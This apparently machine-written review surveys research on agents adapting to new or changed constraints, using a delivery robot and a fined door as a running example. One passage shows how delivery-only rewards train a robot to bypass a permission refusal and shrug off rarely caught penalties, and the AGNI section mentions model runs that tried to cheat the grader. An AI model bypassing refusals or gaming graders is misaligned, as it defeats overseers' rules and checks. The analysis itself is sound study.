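*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) deals with cost budgets that change. In one of its examples, a crop-spraying drone is rewarded for the area it covers, and the cost is the battery power it uses. The method, CAPS, learns from a fixed set of recordings in which every step has both a reward and a cost, and it doesn't need to know the budget until the agent is in use.

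Training produces two estimates for every action: Qʳ, the further reward the agent can expect, and Qᶜ, the further cost it will incur if it then keeps cost as low as possible. CAPS derives several policies from these estimates. One maximises reward alone, another minimises cost alone, and the rest maximise Qʳ − λQᶜ for different values of λ. The policies share most of one network, and the whole process takes little more than two ordinary training runs.

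In use, each policy proposes an action at every state. CAPS keeps a proposal only if

cost so far + Qᶜ ≤ budget,

and then takes the remaining action with the highest Qʳ. If it has to reject every proposal, it takes the one with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose the robot has spent 2 points of a cost budget of 5. One policy would take it through the lobby, adding a cost of 4 and a reward of 9. Another would take it through the corridor, adding a cost of 2.5 and a reward of 7, and a third would take it up the stairs, adding a cost of 0.5 and a reward of 4. The lobby would bring the total cost to 6, so the robot takes the corridor, which has the higher reward of the two routes within budget. If the owner raises the budget to 6, the robot takes the lobby at its next decision, with no change to its weights.

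If the cost estimates are exact and actions have predictable results, CAPS stays within the cost limit whenever that is possible. The guarantee is weaker when results are random, because the same action may lead to a state with low cost or to one with very high cost. One version of CAPS stayed within the cost limits on 34 of 38 benchmark tasks, and on 18 of those 34 it also earned more reward than any of the methods it was compared with. A version with only two policies, one for reward and one for low cost, was competitive.

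None of this would help with door 12. If every recording dates from before the fine, Qᶜ for that door is zero, and CAPS will send the robot through it whatever the budget is.

### What an expert's detour reveals

A robot can learn about a new limit without breaking it by watching people who already know it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the constraints from the reward and examples of good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the constraints. If experienced couriers always walk past door 7, even though going through it would save them time, a constraint probably explains the detour.

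Scobee and Sastry turned this idea into a maximum-likelihood problem in 2019. They assumed that experts usually choose good routes but sometimes choose worse ones. If R(ξ) is the return from a route ξ, and C is a set of constraints, the probability that an expert takes the route is

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

if C allows it, and zero otherwise. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the routes that C allows. Forbidding an attractive route makes Z(C) smaller, which makes the remaining routes more probable. The most likely constraints are therefore those that remove as much of Z(C) as possible without forbidding anything an expert did.

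Suppose a courier can earn 3 points by using door 7, 2 points by using door 4 and nothing by taking the stairs, and ten couriers in a row use door 4. With no constraint, each of them had a 26% chance of choosing that door:

exp(2) / (exp(3) + exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.4 / 28.5.

If door 7 is forbidden, the chance rises to 88%. Over ten couriers, the prohibition makes what they did about 200,000 times as likely.

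Forbidding the stairs as well would raise the chance from 88% to 100%, so maximum likelihood favours that too, even though ten people would probably have avoided the worst route anyway. Maximum likelihood alone would forbid everything the experts didn't do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, starting with the one that explains most, and stop when the next one explains little more.

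Even then, several constraints can fit the same behaviour. The couriers would also use door 4 if the corridor behind door 7 were closed to them, or if the rule applied only to people carrying parcels. They would do the same if using door 7 carried a penalty of 2 points, since the shortcut gains them only 1, or if someone had bricked it up. A map or a model of how the doors work can rule out a bricked-up door. Telling a penalty from a prohibition is harder. If a courier gives up 50 points rather than use door 7, the penalty must be at least about 50, but no finite sacrifice proves that the door is forbidden outright.

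More recordings help only if they distinguish between the possible rules. Another hundred recordings of couriers with parcels would add almost nothing, but one of a courier going through door 7 empty-handed would rule out a general ban.

### Learning the limit without crossing it

A learner that sees only permitted behaviour has no examples of unsafe behaviour. Many methods get these examples by letting an agent explore, but the agent may then break the limit it is meant to learn. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) generates them in a model instead.

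They assume the expert took the best permitted route. If a variation of that route would have earned more reward, it must break a constraint, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. The learner therefore searches for such variations. It first learns from the recordings to predict how the robot moves. It then takes a short stretch of an expert's route, changes the actions slightly at random and predicts where they would lead, without running them on the robot. It also estimates how much reward the robot could still earn from the end of the stretch, since a variation might gain a little now but leave little to earn afterwards. If the total beats the expert's, the learner trains a network to treat the variation as a violation.

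The method, CF-KKT, also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. At such a solution, a small change either brings no gain or violates a constraint. So if the expert could gain by moving slightly further but doesn't, it is probably at the edge of the permitted area.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in four simulated mazes with hidden forbidden areas. They scored each predicted area by dividing its overlap with the true area by the total area the two covered together, so a perfect match would score 1. CF-KKT scored 0.71 on average. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings but needs some recordings that may break the limit, scored 0.43. When a planner used the resulting maps, the robot was in a forbidden area 4–9% of the time with CF-KKT and 14–21% with ICSDICE. Steering caused some of these violations,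 because even with the true map the robot cut corners and broke the limit up to 6% of the time.

On five simulated walking and running robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35–97% compared with ICSDICE. One four-legged robot broke its limit on 15 of every 1,000 steps instead of 82, and earned slightly more reward. That violation rate is still high for a limit that protects people or equipment.

The argument about profitable variations is exact only if the expert is optimal and the learner knows both the reward and the effects of every action. If a courier took a longer route to chat with a colleague, the learner would infer a forbidden area that doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold exactly, and treat a profitable variation as likely evidence of a limit. The argument shows only that a variation breaks the limit somewhere. CF-KKT raises the average violation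 score over the whole stretch, so it may also mark some permitted places as forbidden.

### Learning from costs within a budget

Without demonstrations, the robot has to learn from the costs it incurs. Moeini and colleagues train an agent for this with a method called SCARED. SCARED is a kind of meta-reinforcement learning with fixed weights, but it adds a budget δ that applies to each episode separately. With K episodes in the same building, the aim is to

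maximise E[G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K] subject to E[cost of episode k] ≤ δ for every k.

The agent therefore can't plan to overspend on Monday and make up for it on Tuesday.

SCARED uses a single penalty weight λ for all episodes. The standard approach would give each episode its own weight, but engineers would then have to fix the number of episodes before training, and the weights for later episodes would receive fewer updates, which made training unstable. SCARED applies λ only to cost above the budget. If the budget is 2 and three episodes have costs of 5, 2 and 0, the total excess is 3 + 0 + 0 = 3. If the agent received credit for the unused budget in the third episode, the total would be 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, and staying under the budget in one episode would partly offset exceeding it in another. Training raises λ in proportion to the excess in the worst episode and lowers it when every episode's cost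 is below the budget.

The agent gains nothing from exceeding the budget once λ is large enough. If an extra unit of cost can never earn more than 3 points, for example, a λ of 3 is enough. Moeini and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the procedure can settle only on a policy that earns as much as possible within the budget. But the proof assumes that each update finds the best policy for the current λ, which training a neural network can't guarantee. The proof also doesn't ensure that the network will behave the same way in a building unlike those it trained in.

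They therefore tested the agent on changed layouts. SafeDarkRoom is a 9 by 9 grid with a hidden goal and hidden hazards (25, for example). The agent sees only its own position and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on a hazard. These hazards are the benchmark's "obstacles", but the agent can walk across them, so they work like fined doors. In training, the goal and hazards were mostly near the centre, where the agent starts, but in the tests they were mostly near the edges. Two other tasks used simulated robots that couldn't sense hazards from a distance, and two more used running robots with speed limits.

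In all five tasks, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell over successive episodes. It earned more reward with a larger budget, and nearly all its episodes stayed within budget. SafeMeta, which changes its weights during use but doesn't take the history of earlier episodes as input, did not reduce its violations.

SCARED can thus adapt to a new budget and learn where the costs are, but it has to use some of the budget to learn this. In SafeDarkRoom, an agent finds a hazard only by stepping on it, so it can't safely explore unknown squares on a budget of zero. A nonzero budget lets it make tests like those an ideal agent would make.

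### Checking each action against what is left

SCARED's policy receives the remaining budget as an input, but nothing stops it from choosing an action that is likely to exceed it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a check just before the agent acts. Several networks predict the future cost of each action, and the shield uses the highest prediction, Q. If B is the remaining budget and π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, the shield gives the action a weight of

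π(a) × exp(−max(Q − B, 0)).

The shield then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives door 7 a probability of 60% and door 4 a probability of 40%. The remaining budget is 2, and the predicted future cost is 5 for door 7 and 1 for door 4. The shield multiplies the weight of door 7 by exp(−3), or about 0.05, which reduces its final probability to 7%. That may be acceptable if using the door only incurs a fine, but a robot that uses a forbidden door on 7% of its trips isn't obeying the rule. A version that rules out over-budget actions completely, unless every action is over budget, did about equally well in most tasks.

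The table shows average reward and cost per episode in three of the five tasks.

| Task | Reward: SCARED | Reward: with shield | Cost: SCARED | Cost: with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant, speed limit | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

SCARED is sometimes too cautious. With a budget of about 1 in SafeDarkRoom, it earned a total reward of less than 10 over all its episodes, while the shielded agent earned more than 40 and stayed within the budget. But in HalfCheetah, the shield made the agent much more cautious, perhaps because its predictions were least accurate there.

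In the two navigation tasks, the shielded agent incurred a higher safety cost than SCARED at first, and a lower one only from the second or third episode. Kwon and colleagues also require only its average cost over all episodes to stay within the budget, which is easier than keeping every episode within it. That is a weakness if the first episode must be safe. Their theorem limits how much the safety margin can shrink in one step, given the prediction errors, but they say it doesn't certify the safety of the agent as a whole.

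In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) try to teach the same behaviour by imitation. Earlier versions copied the learning history of an ordinary safe algorithm and adapted badly. The new teacher searches more widely when it has more budget left and avoids places where it has already incurred a penalty. Once it finds a reward, or goes over the speed limit for the first time, it switches to an expert policy. The researchers had to design the search separately for each kind of task, so they supplied much of the knowledge of how to look for a limit themselves.

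They also added a correction during use. If an episode exceeds the budget, the agent makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely in the next one. The corrected agent had a lower average cost than plain imitation in all five tasks, but got less reward by the end in four of them. They didn't compare it with SCARED or the shield.

Their most useful finding is that an agent with a low average cost may still exceed its limit often, or by a lot. In HalfCheetah, the corrected agent had a lower average cost than plain imitation but exceeded its budget in more episodes (15.8% compared with 12.3%). In Ant, it exceeded the budget about half as often as plain imitation, but by about 12 points each time instead of 6, so the average excess across all episodes was the same. The results for SCARED and the shield are mostly average costs, so it is hard to tell how safe either would be in a given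 episode.

### Starting from a policy that is safe everywhere

Test results can't guarantee that the agent will stay within its limit while it learns. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves such a guarantee under three strong assumptions: the agent can practise freely in a simulator, where violations do no harm; the real task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks; and there is a single policy that satisfies the constraint in every possible task by some margin ξ.

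The sixteen-door problem meets the last condition if the owner tolerates an average of 0.1 fines per trip. A robot that picks one door at random and uses only that door incurs 1/16 = 0.0625 fines per trip on average, whichever door carries the fine, so its margin is 0.0375. With a budget of zero, even a robot that never leaves its charging station has no margin, because its average can't fall below zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a strict prohibition written as a budget of zero.

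In training, the algorithm collects enough representative tasks to resemble nearly any task the agent might meet. It finds a good policy for each one, as well as the policy that is safe in all of them. In the real task, it starts with the safe policy and picks the candidate that promises the highest reward. It then uses the candidate on a small share α of trips and the safe policy on the rest. If the candidate might lead to a fine on every trip, α must satisfy

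(1 − α) × 0.0625 + α × 1 ≤ 0.1,

so the robot can use the candidate on at most one trip in 25. The algorithm compares the rewards and costs it observes with those it predicted. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the candidate and tries another. If they agree, it gradually raises α.

With high probability, every policy that the agent uses along the way satisfies the constraint. This is a limit on average cost, so the robot may still pay a fine on a particular trip. The number of real interactions it needs is, up to logarithmic factors, of the order of

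C / (ξ²ε²(1 − γ)⁵).

Here C is the number of representative tasks, ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best one, and γ is the discount factor. Halving the safety margin at least quadruples the number of interactions. At γ = 0.9, the last factor alone multiplies that number by 100,000, but the formula leaves out constants, so it doesn't give the actual number of trips. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest sets of tasks.

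Without a training phase, the best comparable methods need more interactions as the number of states and actions grows. Training therefore saves the most interactions when a few tasks can represent a large environment, as sixteen possible fines do in a building with thousands of positions. If the tasks vary evenly in many ways at once, C becomes so large that training hardly helps.

The experiment used a small 7 by 7 grid, with the hazards in the same places in every task. The tasks differed only in how often the agent moved in a random direction. A direct route between the hazards was best when the agent rarely slipped, and a longer route along the edge was best when it slipped often. All the methods kept to the limit, and the new method lost about half as much reward while learning as its best competitor. The guarantee wouldn't apply to a fine that starts at 5 p.m. if no training task had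 included such a fine.

### A rule that leaves no trace

All these methods need some sign of the limit, such as a recorded cost, an expert's detour or a fine. Moeini and colleagues state that their method requires a cost signal. Now suppose the robot must not use door 7, but the door opens normally, nobody charges for it, and there is no notice and no one to imitate. Everything the robot experiences is equally likely whether or not the door is forbidden:

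P(experience | forbidden) = P(experience | allowed).

Bayes' rule then leaves the robot's belief unchanged. If it starts with a 10% suspicion that the door is forbidden, it should still have a 10% suspicion after a thousand trouble-free trips. A single trip without a bill would have ruled out a reliable fine, but it is no evidence about this rule. An agent that learns only from rewards and costs doesn't keep the suspicion. It learns that door 7 saves time and incurs no cost, so it uses the door on every trip.

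An agent may also encounter a prohibition as a refusal, which is easy to misread. Suppose the robot holds its badge to the reader and door 7 stays locked. The reader may be broken, in which case the robot's owner would want it to adapt by going round through the loading bay. But the robot may instead lack permission to enter, and then the same detour breaks a rule. If training rewards only deliveries, the robot earns 10 points for getting in through the loading bay and nothing for giving up, whatever the reason for the refusal, so training will make the detour more likely in both cases. Practice with stuck doors and changed keys could make the problem worse by making the robot better at finding ways round obstacles.

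Penalties help only if someone notices the breach. Suppose a forbidden delivery earns the robot 10 points, and a supervisor catches one breach in ten and deducts 50 points. The average penalty is then 5 points, so the robot still gains an average of 5 points per forbidden delivery.

Treating every refusal as a prohibition would be safe, but the robot would stop at every faulty reader. It could also ask. Suppose four refusals in five are faults, and getting an answer takes two minutes, which lowers the score by 2 points. Asking first earns an average of 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 points and breaks no rules. Always going round earns 10 points and breaks a rule one time in five. A training score that counts only deliveries and minutes will therefore be higher for a robot that never asks. To change that, engineers have to detect breaches during training and include them in the score, or put the rule in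 a separate specification that blocks the action whatever the robot would gain.

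## Does an explicit model of the rules make adaptation faster?

If a rule about door 7 sits in a separate specification, someone can change it without touching the robot's policy. Engineers can also store the robot's knowledge of the building separately, as a model of where each action leads and what reward or penalty it brings. In model-based reinforcement learning, the robot uses this model to plan its route before each trip. A model-free method such as Q-learning stores only the learned values of actions and has no model from which to recalculate them.

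### One changed entry in the map

Suppose the robot is at a junction on its way to the mail room. The lobby is one minute away, and door 7 leads straight from there to the mail room. Using the lobby's side exit instead adds a minute. A bypass avoids the lobby but takes three minutes. If a delivery earns 10 points and each minute loses 1, the route through door 7 is worth 9 points, the side exit 8 and the bypass 7.

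Door 7 now carries a fine of 5 points, and the robot has found out which door it is. It changes one number in its map, the reward for going through door 7, and recalculates the value of every place with

V(s) = max [r(s, a) + V(s′)],

where the maximum runs over the available actions and s′ is the place that action a leads to. (This leaves out chance and discounting.) The route through door 7 is now worth 4, so the robot takes the side exit on its next trip.

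The Q-learning robot needed 17 trips to correct its choice at a similar junction. A planner makes the same chain of corrections by calculation. In a building with 1,000 positions and four possible moves at each, 100 passes over the map take 400,000 small calculations, which an ordinary processor finishes in well under a second.

In the sixteen-door problem, a robot with a map still needs four trips to identify the fined door, though the map helps it choose routes that split the doors evenly. The map saves fines afterwards, because a robot that relies on stored values would keep paying them at that door even after it had enough evidence to avoid it.

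### Why a bricked-up door is harder than a fine

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, lies somewhere between a map and a table of values. For each place s, the robot stores M(s, s′), the number of times it expects to visit each place s′ later if it keeps to its present policy. It stores the rewards separately, and multiplies the two to get a value:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′).

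On the lobby route, the robot expects to visit the lobby, door 7 and the mail room once each. When door 7 starts to carry a fine, the robot changes r(door 7) from 0 to −5. The value of the lobby route drops from 9 to 4 at once, and the robot takes the bypass on its next trip.

Now suppose someone bricks up door 7 instead. No reward has changed, and M still predicts that the lobby route ends with a visit to the mail room, so the robot rates that route at 9 and walks into a dead end. M stores only a total, with no record that the visit depended on door 7, so the robot can't correct the prediction by changing one entry. It has to walk the route again and pass the correction back from place to place, much as Q-learning does with values. A map stores door 7's connection to the mail room as a separate fact, so one edit corrects every route that uses the door.

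Even when the robot adjusts quickly to a fine, it can miss the best route. M still reflects the old policy, under which the robot goes through door 7 after reaching the lobby. The robot therefore rates the lobby route at 4, although the side exit would make it worth 8. It takes the bypass instead and earns one point less per trip than a planner, which would find the side exit.

### What people know before they start playing

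Cognitive scientists have argued for explicit models by looking at how people learn new games. People need far less practice than trained agents, and one explanation is that they already know a lot about objects. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested this explanation by changing a game so that this knowledge no longer helped.

The researchers built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, fetches a key and reaches a door. Nobody told the players the goal. They then changed how the game looked, or how its controls worked, while keeping its layout and reward the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

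| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Platforms and ladders have no consistent look | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects are hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are masked | 20 | 40 |

With all the cues masked, people moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. To check that the new versions weren't just harder to see, they trained a curiosity-driven agent on a smaller game with similar changes. Its performance hardly changed, except that it took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. In the unaltered smaller game, the agent needed about 4 million actions, compared with 3,000 for people.

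The ladder version comes closest to a new constraint. The ladders looked normal but didn't respond to the usual key, and people still finished in under four minutes. The experiment shows that people depend heavily on what they already know, but it doesn't show how they store that knowledge. A habit of walking towards anything that stands out could explain part of the result without any model of the rules.

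### Programs that learn the rules of a game

EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent, implements the cognitive scientists' idea as a program. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave it a language for describing simple video games in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Each description lists the classes of object, how objects move, what happens when two of them touch and how the player wins or loses. EMPA uses Bayes' rule to find the description that best explains what it has seen, then uses that description to simulate future moves.

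EMPA also plans its own tests. If it has never seen the player touch a blue square, it may work out a long route just to touch one. When the researchers replaced these tests with occasional random moves, EMPA failed badly at games in which the player must complete several steps before finding out how to win.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They scored learning efficiency by multiplying the share of levels completed by the number completed per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the games, while Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of them. In one game, the player needs a key to leave each level. In a variant that required three keys, people and EMPA won every level within 2,000 steps. Double DQN took 800,000 steps to reach the third level and got no further.

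EMPA had two large advantages over Double DQN. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, and it described rules in a subset of the language in which many such games are written. Tsividis and colleagues say they don't regard Double DQN as a fair baseline, since it starts without any of this knowledge. Each game was new to EMPA, so the study measures how fast it learns rules, not how fast it replaces a rule that has changed.

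Schema Networks, which Kansky and others introduced in 2017, learned small cause-and-effect rules from Breakout, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick, and planned backwards from the reward. Without more training, the system played versions with a higher paddle or an extra wall much better than a standard neural agent of the time. It also received objects instead of pixels, but object lists alone hadn't protected agents such as SCoBots from most changes to how a game works, so the learned rules probably mattered. However, the ball bounces off a new wall just as it does off the old ones, so these versions tested whether the system could reuse its rules in a new layout, which is easier than discovering that a rule has changed.

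More recent systems use language models to write the rules down. In WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), a language model uses the agent's experience to write a program that predicts what the environment will do, and the agent plans with that program. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) instead produces a program that chooses actions directly, and uses feedback to tune the program's numerical settings.

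### Rewriting a policy from source code

An agent that can read the environment's source code doesn't have to infer the rules. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave such code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-6 Astra. Codex wrote a policy as an ordinary program, then tested and revised it, using up to 1,600 episodes per task. The finished program ran without the language model and received only the observations a conventional agent would receive.

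These programs beat the model-free agents in 15 of 16 tasks that allowed practice. In DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must unlock a door, Codex needed 1,789 steps of practice to reach an 80% success rate, while DreamerV3, a strong model-based learner, needed 400,000. The comparison leaves out everything GPT-6 Astra had learned beforehand.

The researchers then changed some of the tasks and let Codex revise the program once. Codex received the old program, the source code and a description of the new setting, but it could not run the environment, see scores or even test the program on made-up observations. The table shows the percentage of episodes won or completed, averaged over three runs.

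| Task and change | Old program | After one revision |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey: view cut from 7 × 7 squares to 5 × 5 | 0 | 100 |
| FourRooms: view cut from 7 × 7 squares to 5 × 5 | 1 | 98.7 |
| Moving obstacles: 16 × 16 grid instead of 8 × 8 | 83.7 | 100 |
| Moving obstacles: 5 × 5 grid with random starting positions | 18.7 | 100 |
| StarCraft: 10 units against 11, instead of 8 against 9 | could not run | 94.3 |
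| StarCraft: 5 units against 6, instead of 8 against 9 | could not run | 13.7 |
| StarCraft: 27 units against 30, instead of 8 against 9 | could not run | 0 |
| StarCraft, 8 against 9: sight radius cut from 9 to 5 | 4 | 1.7 |
| StarCraft, 8 against 9: sight radius raised from 9 to 15 | 97.7 | 71.3 |

In the grid worlds, a single revision was nearly always enough. Several of the old programs had failed only because their input arrived in a new format, which a programmer can fix by reading the code. The StarCraft results varied much more, and with the wider sight radius the revision made a good program worse. Codex had the correct rules each time, but the rules of combat don't include a strategy for winning when outnumbered.

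The researchers changed what the agent could see, the size of the map, the starting positions or the number of units, and told Codex what the new setting was. None of the changes was a hidden fine or an unannounced rule, so the results show only how well a coding agent can act on announced changes to these settings.

### How much depends on having the source

The same team also had Codex write policies without the source code, using only the task descriptions, the input format and feedback from practice. Across the 16 tasks with practice, the average score was higher with the source code in eight, lower in three and the same in five. The policies scored 100% in all four grid worlds either way. The largest gap was in making a two-legged robot walk, where the average score was 296 with the source code and 236 without it.

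One benefit of basing programs on the source code was that they could explore less. In FourRooms, the source shows that each inner wall has exactly one opening, so once a program had seen that opening, it could treat the rest of the wall as solid and stop exploring it. These programs averaged 28.4 actions per episode, compared with 34.4 for programs written without the source, though the two groups were checked on different sets of layouts.

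The source code made far more difference when Codex couldn't practise. In a simulated kitchen, Codex had to write a policy from fixed recordings, few of which showed all four chores being completed. Its programs completed all four in 92% of episodes with the source code and 3% without it. The code showed exactly when each chore counted as finished, so Codex could tell which recorded movements belonged to which chore.

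Practice can thus make up for much of the missing source code, at least on these tasks. But the tasks are all public benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra may have learned a good deal about their rules in training. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test revision when the agent had neither interaction nor the source code. That would be the hardest case, and the kitchen result suggests that the agent might do badly.

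The method can be cheap when the source code is available. At OpenAI's standard prices, developing a policy with the source code cost an average of $0.91 for a grid world and $17.13 for a StarCraft task. A warehouse operator could apply the method to a simulator or to the software that schedules the robots. However, a building has no source code, and a simulator written before a fine was introduced won't include it.

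### Learning from how an attempt fails

A robot can learn to predict physical outcomes and use its prediction errors to work out what has changed. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SCOUT with two networks, a policy and a model that predicts what the robot will observe after an action. Both use the same short list of numbers, q, which comes to represent a hidden property such as the centre of mass of an uneven bar. After each attempt, the robot adjusts q in small gradient steps to reduce its prediction error, leaving the networks' weights fixed.

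Training repeats this adjustment on many simulated objects and tests whether the new q leads to a better next action. Reducing the prediction error therefore also tends to improve the robot's choices.

The bar's tilt shows which way to move the grip and roughly how far, while a pass-or-fail score would show only that the grip was wrong. In simulation, SCOUT needed an average of 2.8 attempts to lift a bar. The same kind of policy needed 5.0 without adaptation, and 3.4 when it could read the history of its attempts but didn't use prediction errors to correct q. With doors that looked alike but opened in different ways, SCOUT succeeded within 20 steps 97% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy that read its history.

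SCOUT was less efficient with properties it had not trained on. When the researchers left some positions of the centre of mass out of its training, it took an average of 4.6 attempts to lift bars with those positions, little better than the policy without adaptation, which had trained on the full range. With unfamiliar amounts of friction, it did nearly as well as with familiar ones. When SCOUT, trained only in simulation, controlled a real robot, adaptation reduced the average number of attempts from 3.0–3.6 to 1.8–2.7, depending on the bar's centre of mass.

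All these tests involved physical properties. SCOUT wouldn't detect a fine on door 7, because the door would open as predicted and the prediction error would not change q.

A robot may not need to work out what has changed if it already has a behaviour that suits the new conditions. ROAM, the method in *Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, 2026), estimates the value of several trained behaviours in the present situation, then selects and adapts the most promising ones within a single episode. With ROAM, a four-legged robot moved forward with roller skates on its feet, and Chen and colleagues report that the method adapted more than twice as efficiently as existing ones. It only works if at least one of the trained behaviours is useful in the new conditions.

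Hashash, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents*, propose that an agent should follow its trained policy while its predictions hold and reason with a world model only when they fail. They report that, in a driving simulation, this approach handled unforeseen situations better than Q-learning or a Bayesian method, and that its inference was more than 36% more efficient.

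### Letting people edit the rules

When people already know the new rule, they can give it to the robot directly. Khandelwal and colleagues propose an editable specification with three kinds of entry: conditions under which an action makes sense, hard constraints, and soft preferences. They would store it as a knowledge graph, a network of facts and relations that a program can check. Before each action, a filter removes the options that the constraints forbid and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

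Suppose that in the lobby, a robot's policy gives door 7 a probability of 60%, the side exit 30% and turning back 10%. After an operator forbids door 7, the probabilities become 0%, 75% and 25%. The change takes effect at the next step without any training, and the operator can trace it to that edit. If the robot were fine-tuned instead, it would be much harder to say why it had changed its route.

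But the filter doesn't plan, so at the junction the policy still sends the robot to the lobby because door 7 used to be the fastest way out. The robot loses little time if there is a side exit, but without one it has to turn back. A planner that used the same rule would avoid the lobby from the start. Khandelwal and colleagues accept that a policy may perform badly when an edit removes many of its usual actions, and would allow limited fine-tuning to repair this.

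The paper by Khandelwal and colleagues offers an argument but no experiments. Earlier research showed that a filter can enforce fixed rules, but whether people can keep editing such rules reliably is an open question. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest measuring how often an agent succeeds and how often it breaks rules immediately after an edit, and how quickly fine-tuning restores its performance.

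Khandelwal and colleagues also identify a serious risk that a symbol in the specification may not match what the robot perceives. An operator can correctly forbid "door 7", but if the robot's cameras can't tell it from door 8, the filter may block the wrong door or neither. The proposal also doesn't explain how a robot could edit the specification on its own after an unexplained fine, which they leave for future research.

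### When the constraint doesn't fit the model

A robot can edit a rule only if its rule language can express the change. In EMPA's language, the result of a collision depends on the classes of the two objects. If all sixteen doors look alike and count as one class, such a rule can't put a fine on door 7 alone. Khandelwal and colleagues similarly distinguish edits that use the existing vocabulary from edits that extend it, and the latter may require some fine-tuning.

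If an agent's language for describing rules is too narrow to express the real one, each new piece of evidence can make its model less accurate. Suppose again that every trip after 5 p.m. incurs a fine, but the robot's map can record fines only by door. On Monday evening the robot pays a fine after using door 1, so it marks door 1. On Tuesday evening it tries door 2 and marks that too. After 16 evenings it has marked every door in the building, even though all of them are free to use in the morning.

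A richer language would avoid this, but the search would take longer. With only ten classes of object, EMPA's language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. If all were equally likely, identifying one would take at least 125 yes-or-no answers, compared with four for the sixteen doors. EMPA can manage this search because it gets much more information from each frame of a game than a yes-or-no answer would provide, whereas the delivery robot gets one bill per trip.

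A model can also contain a mistake that the planner then seeks out. Suppose a map has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a shortcut behind each of the sixteen doors, and any such shortcut would look like the fastest route. The chance that there is at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%.

So even though the map is right about 95% of the doors, the robot will plan a route through a wall more than half the time. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that the policies their method writes from source code may be unreliable if the real environment behaves differently.

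If the map shows a false shortcut, the robot will soon discover the error, because it will try the shortcut. If the map makes a door look worse than it is, the mistake can last much longer because the robot avoids the door, as it could with door 7 after the fine had ended. People make this kind of mistake too. Dubey and colleagues built a small game with a robot, a princess and several rewards hidden in empty space. The 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

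## Do language-model agents notice and diagnose a changed rule?

Language-model agents bring many assumptions to a task, much as those players did when they headed for the princess. An agent working in a computer terminal expects that it can save files in its working folder and that familiar commands will work as usual. These assumptions aren't in the task description, and the agent may never state them. If one of them stops being true, the agent has several things to do before it can finish the task.

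Suppose the delivery robot runs on a language model, and there is now a fine for using door 7. The robot meets the change when it uses the door and gets an unusually large bill. It recognises the change if it takes the bill as a sign that something is different, rather than as a clerk's mistake. It diagnoses the change by working out that door 7 is responsible, and then it has to revise its plan and go another way. If it had an 80% chance of completing each stage it reached, it would complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Researchers can't tell from the success rate which stage went wrong, so they also have to read the record of what the agent did.

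### Breaking one assumption at a time

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes AGNI, a program that takes a terminal task an agent can already do and changes one thing the agent relied on. Each task has an instruction, a software environment and a script that grades the result. AGNI changes only the environment, and nobody tells the agent about the change.

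AGNI relies on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at every step. GPT-5.5 first attempts the original task eight times. If at least one attempt passes, it lists the assumptions behind the attempts, such as which files exist, which commands work, where the agent may write and how programs respond. It then proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions, and builds an altered environment and a new solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the new solution passes, the old one fails, and GPT-5.5 passes the altered task in at least one of eight fresh attempts. It also discards changes where GPT-5.5 passed without adapting or tried to cheat the grader.

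One task is to count the lines in log files that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. AGNI saves the same logs in a different text encoding, which puts an extra zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search returns a count of zero without an error message. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini doubted the zero counts, inspected the raw bytes, found the new encoding and reported the right counts. In another, the stronger GPT-5.5 also noticed that the zero counts looked odd, but it repeated the same kind of search and concluded that the words weren't there.

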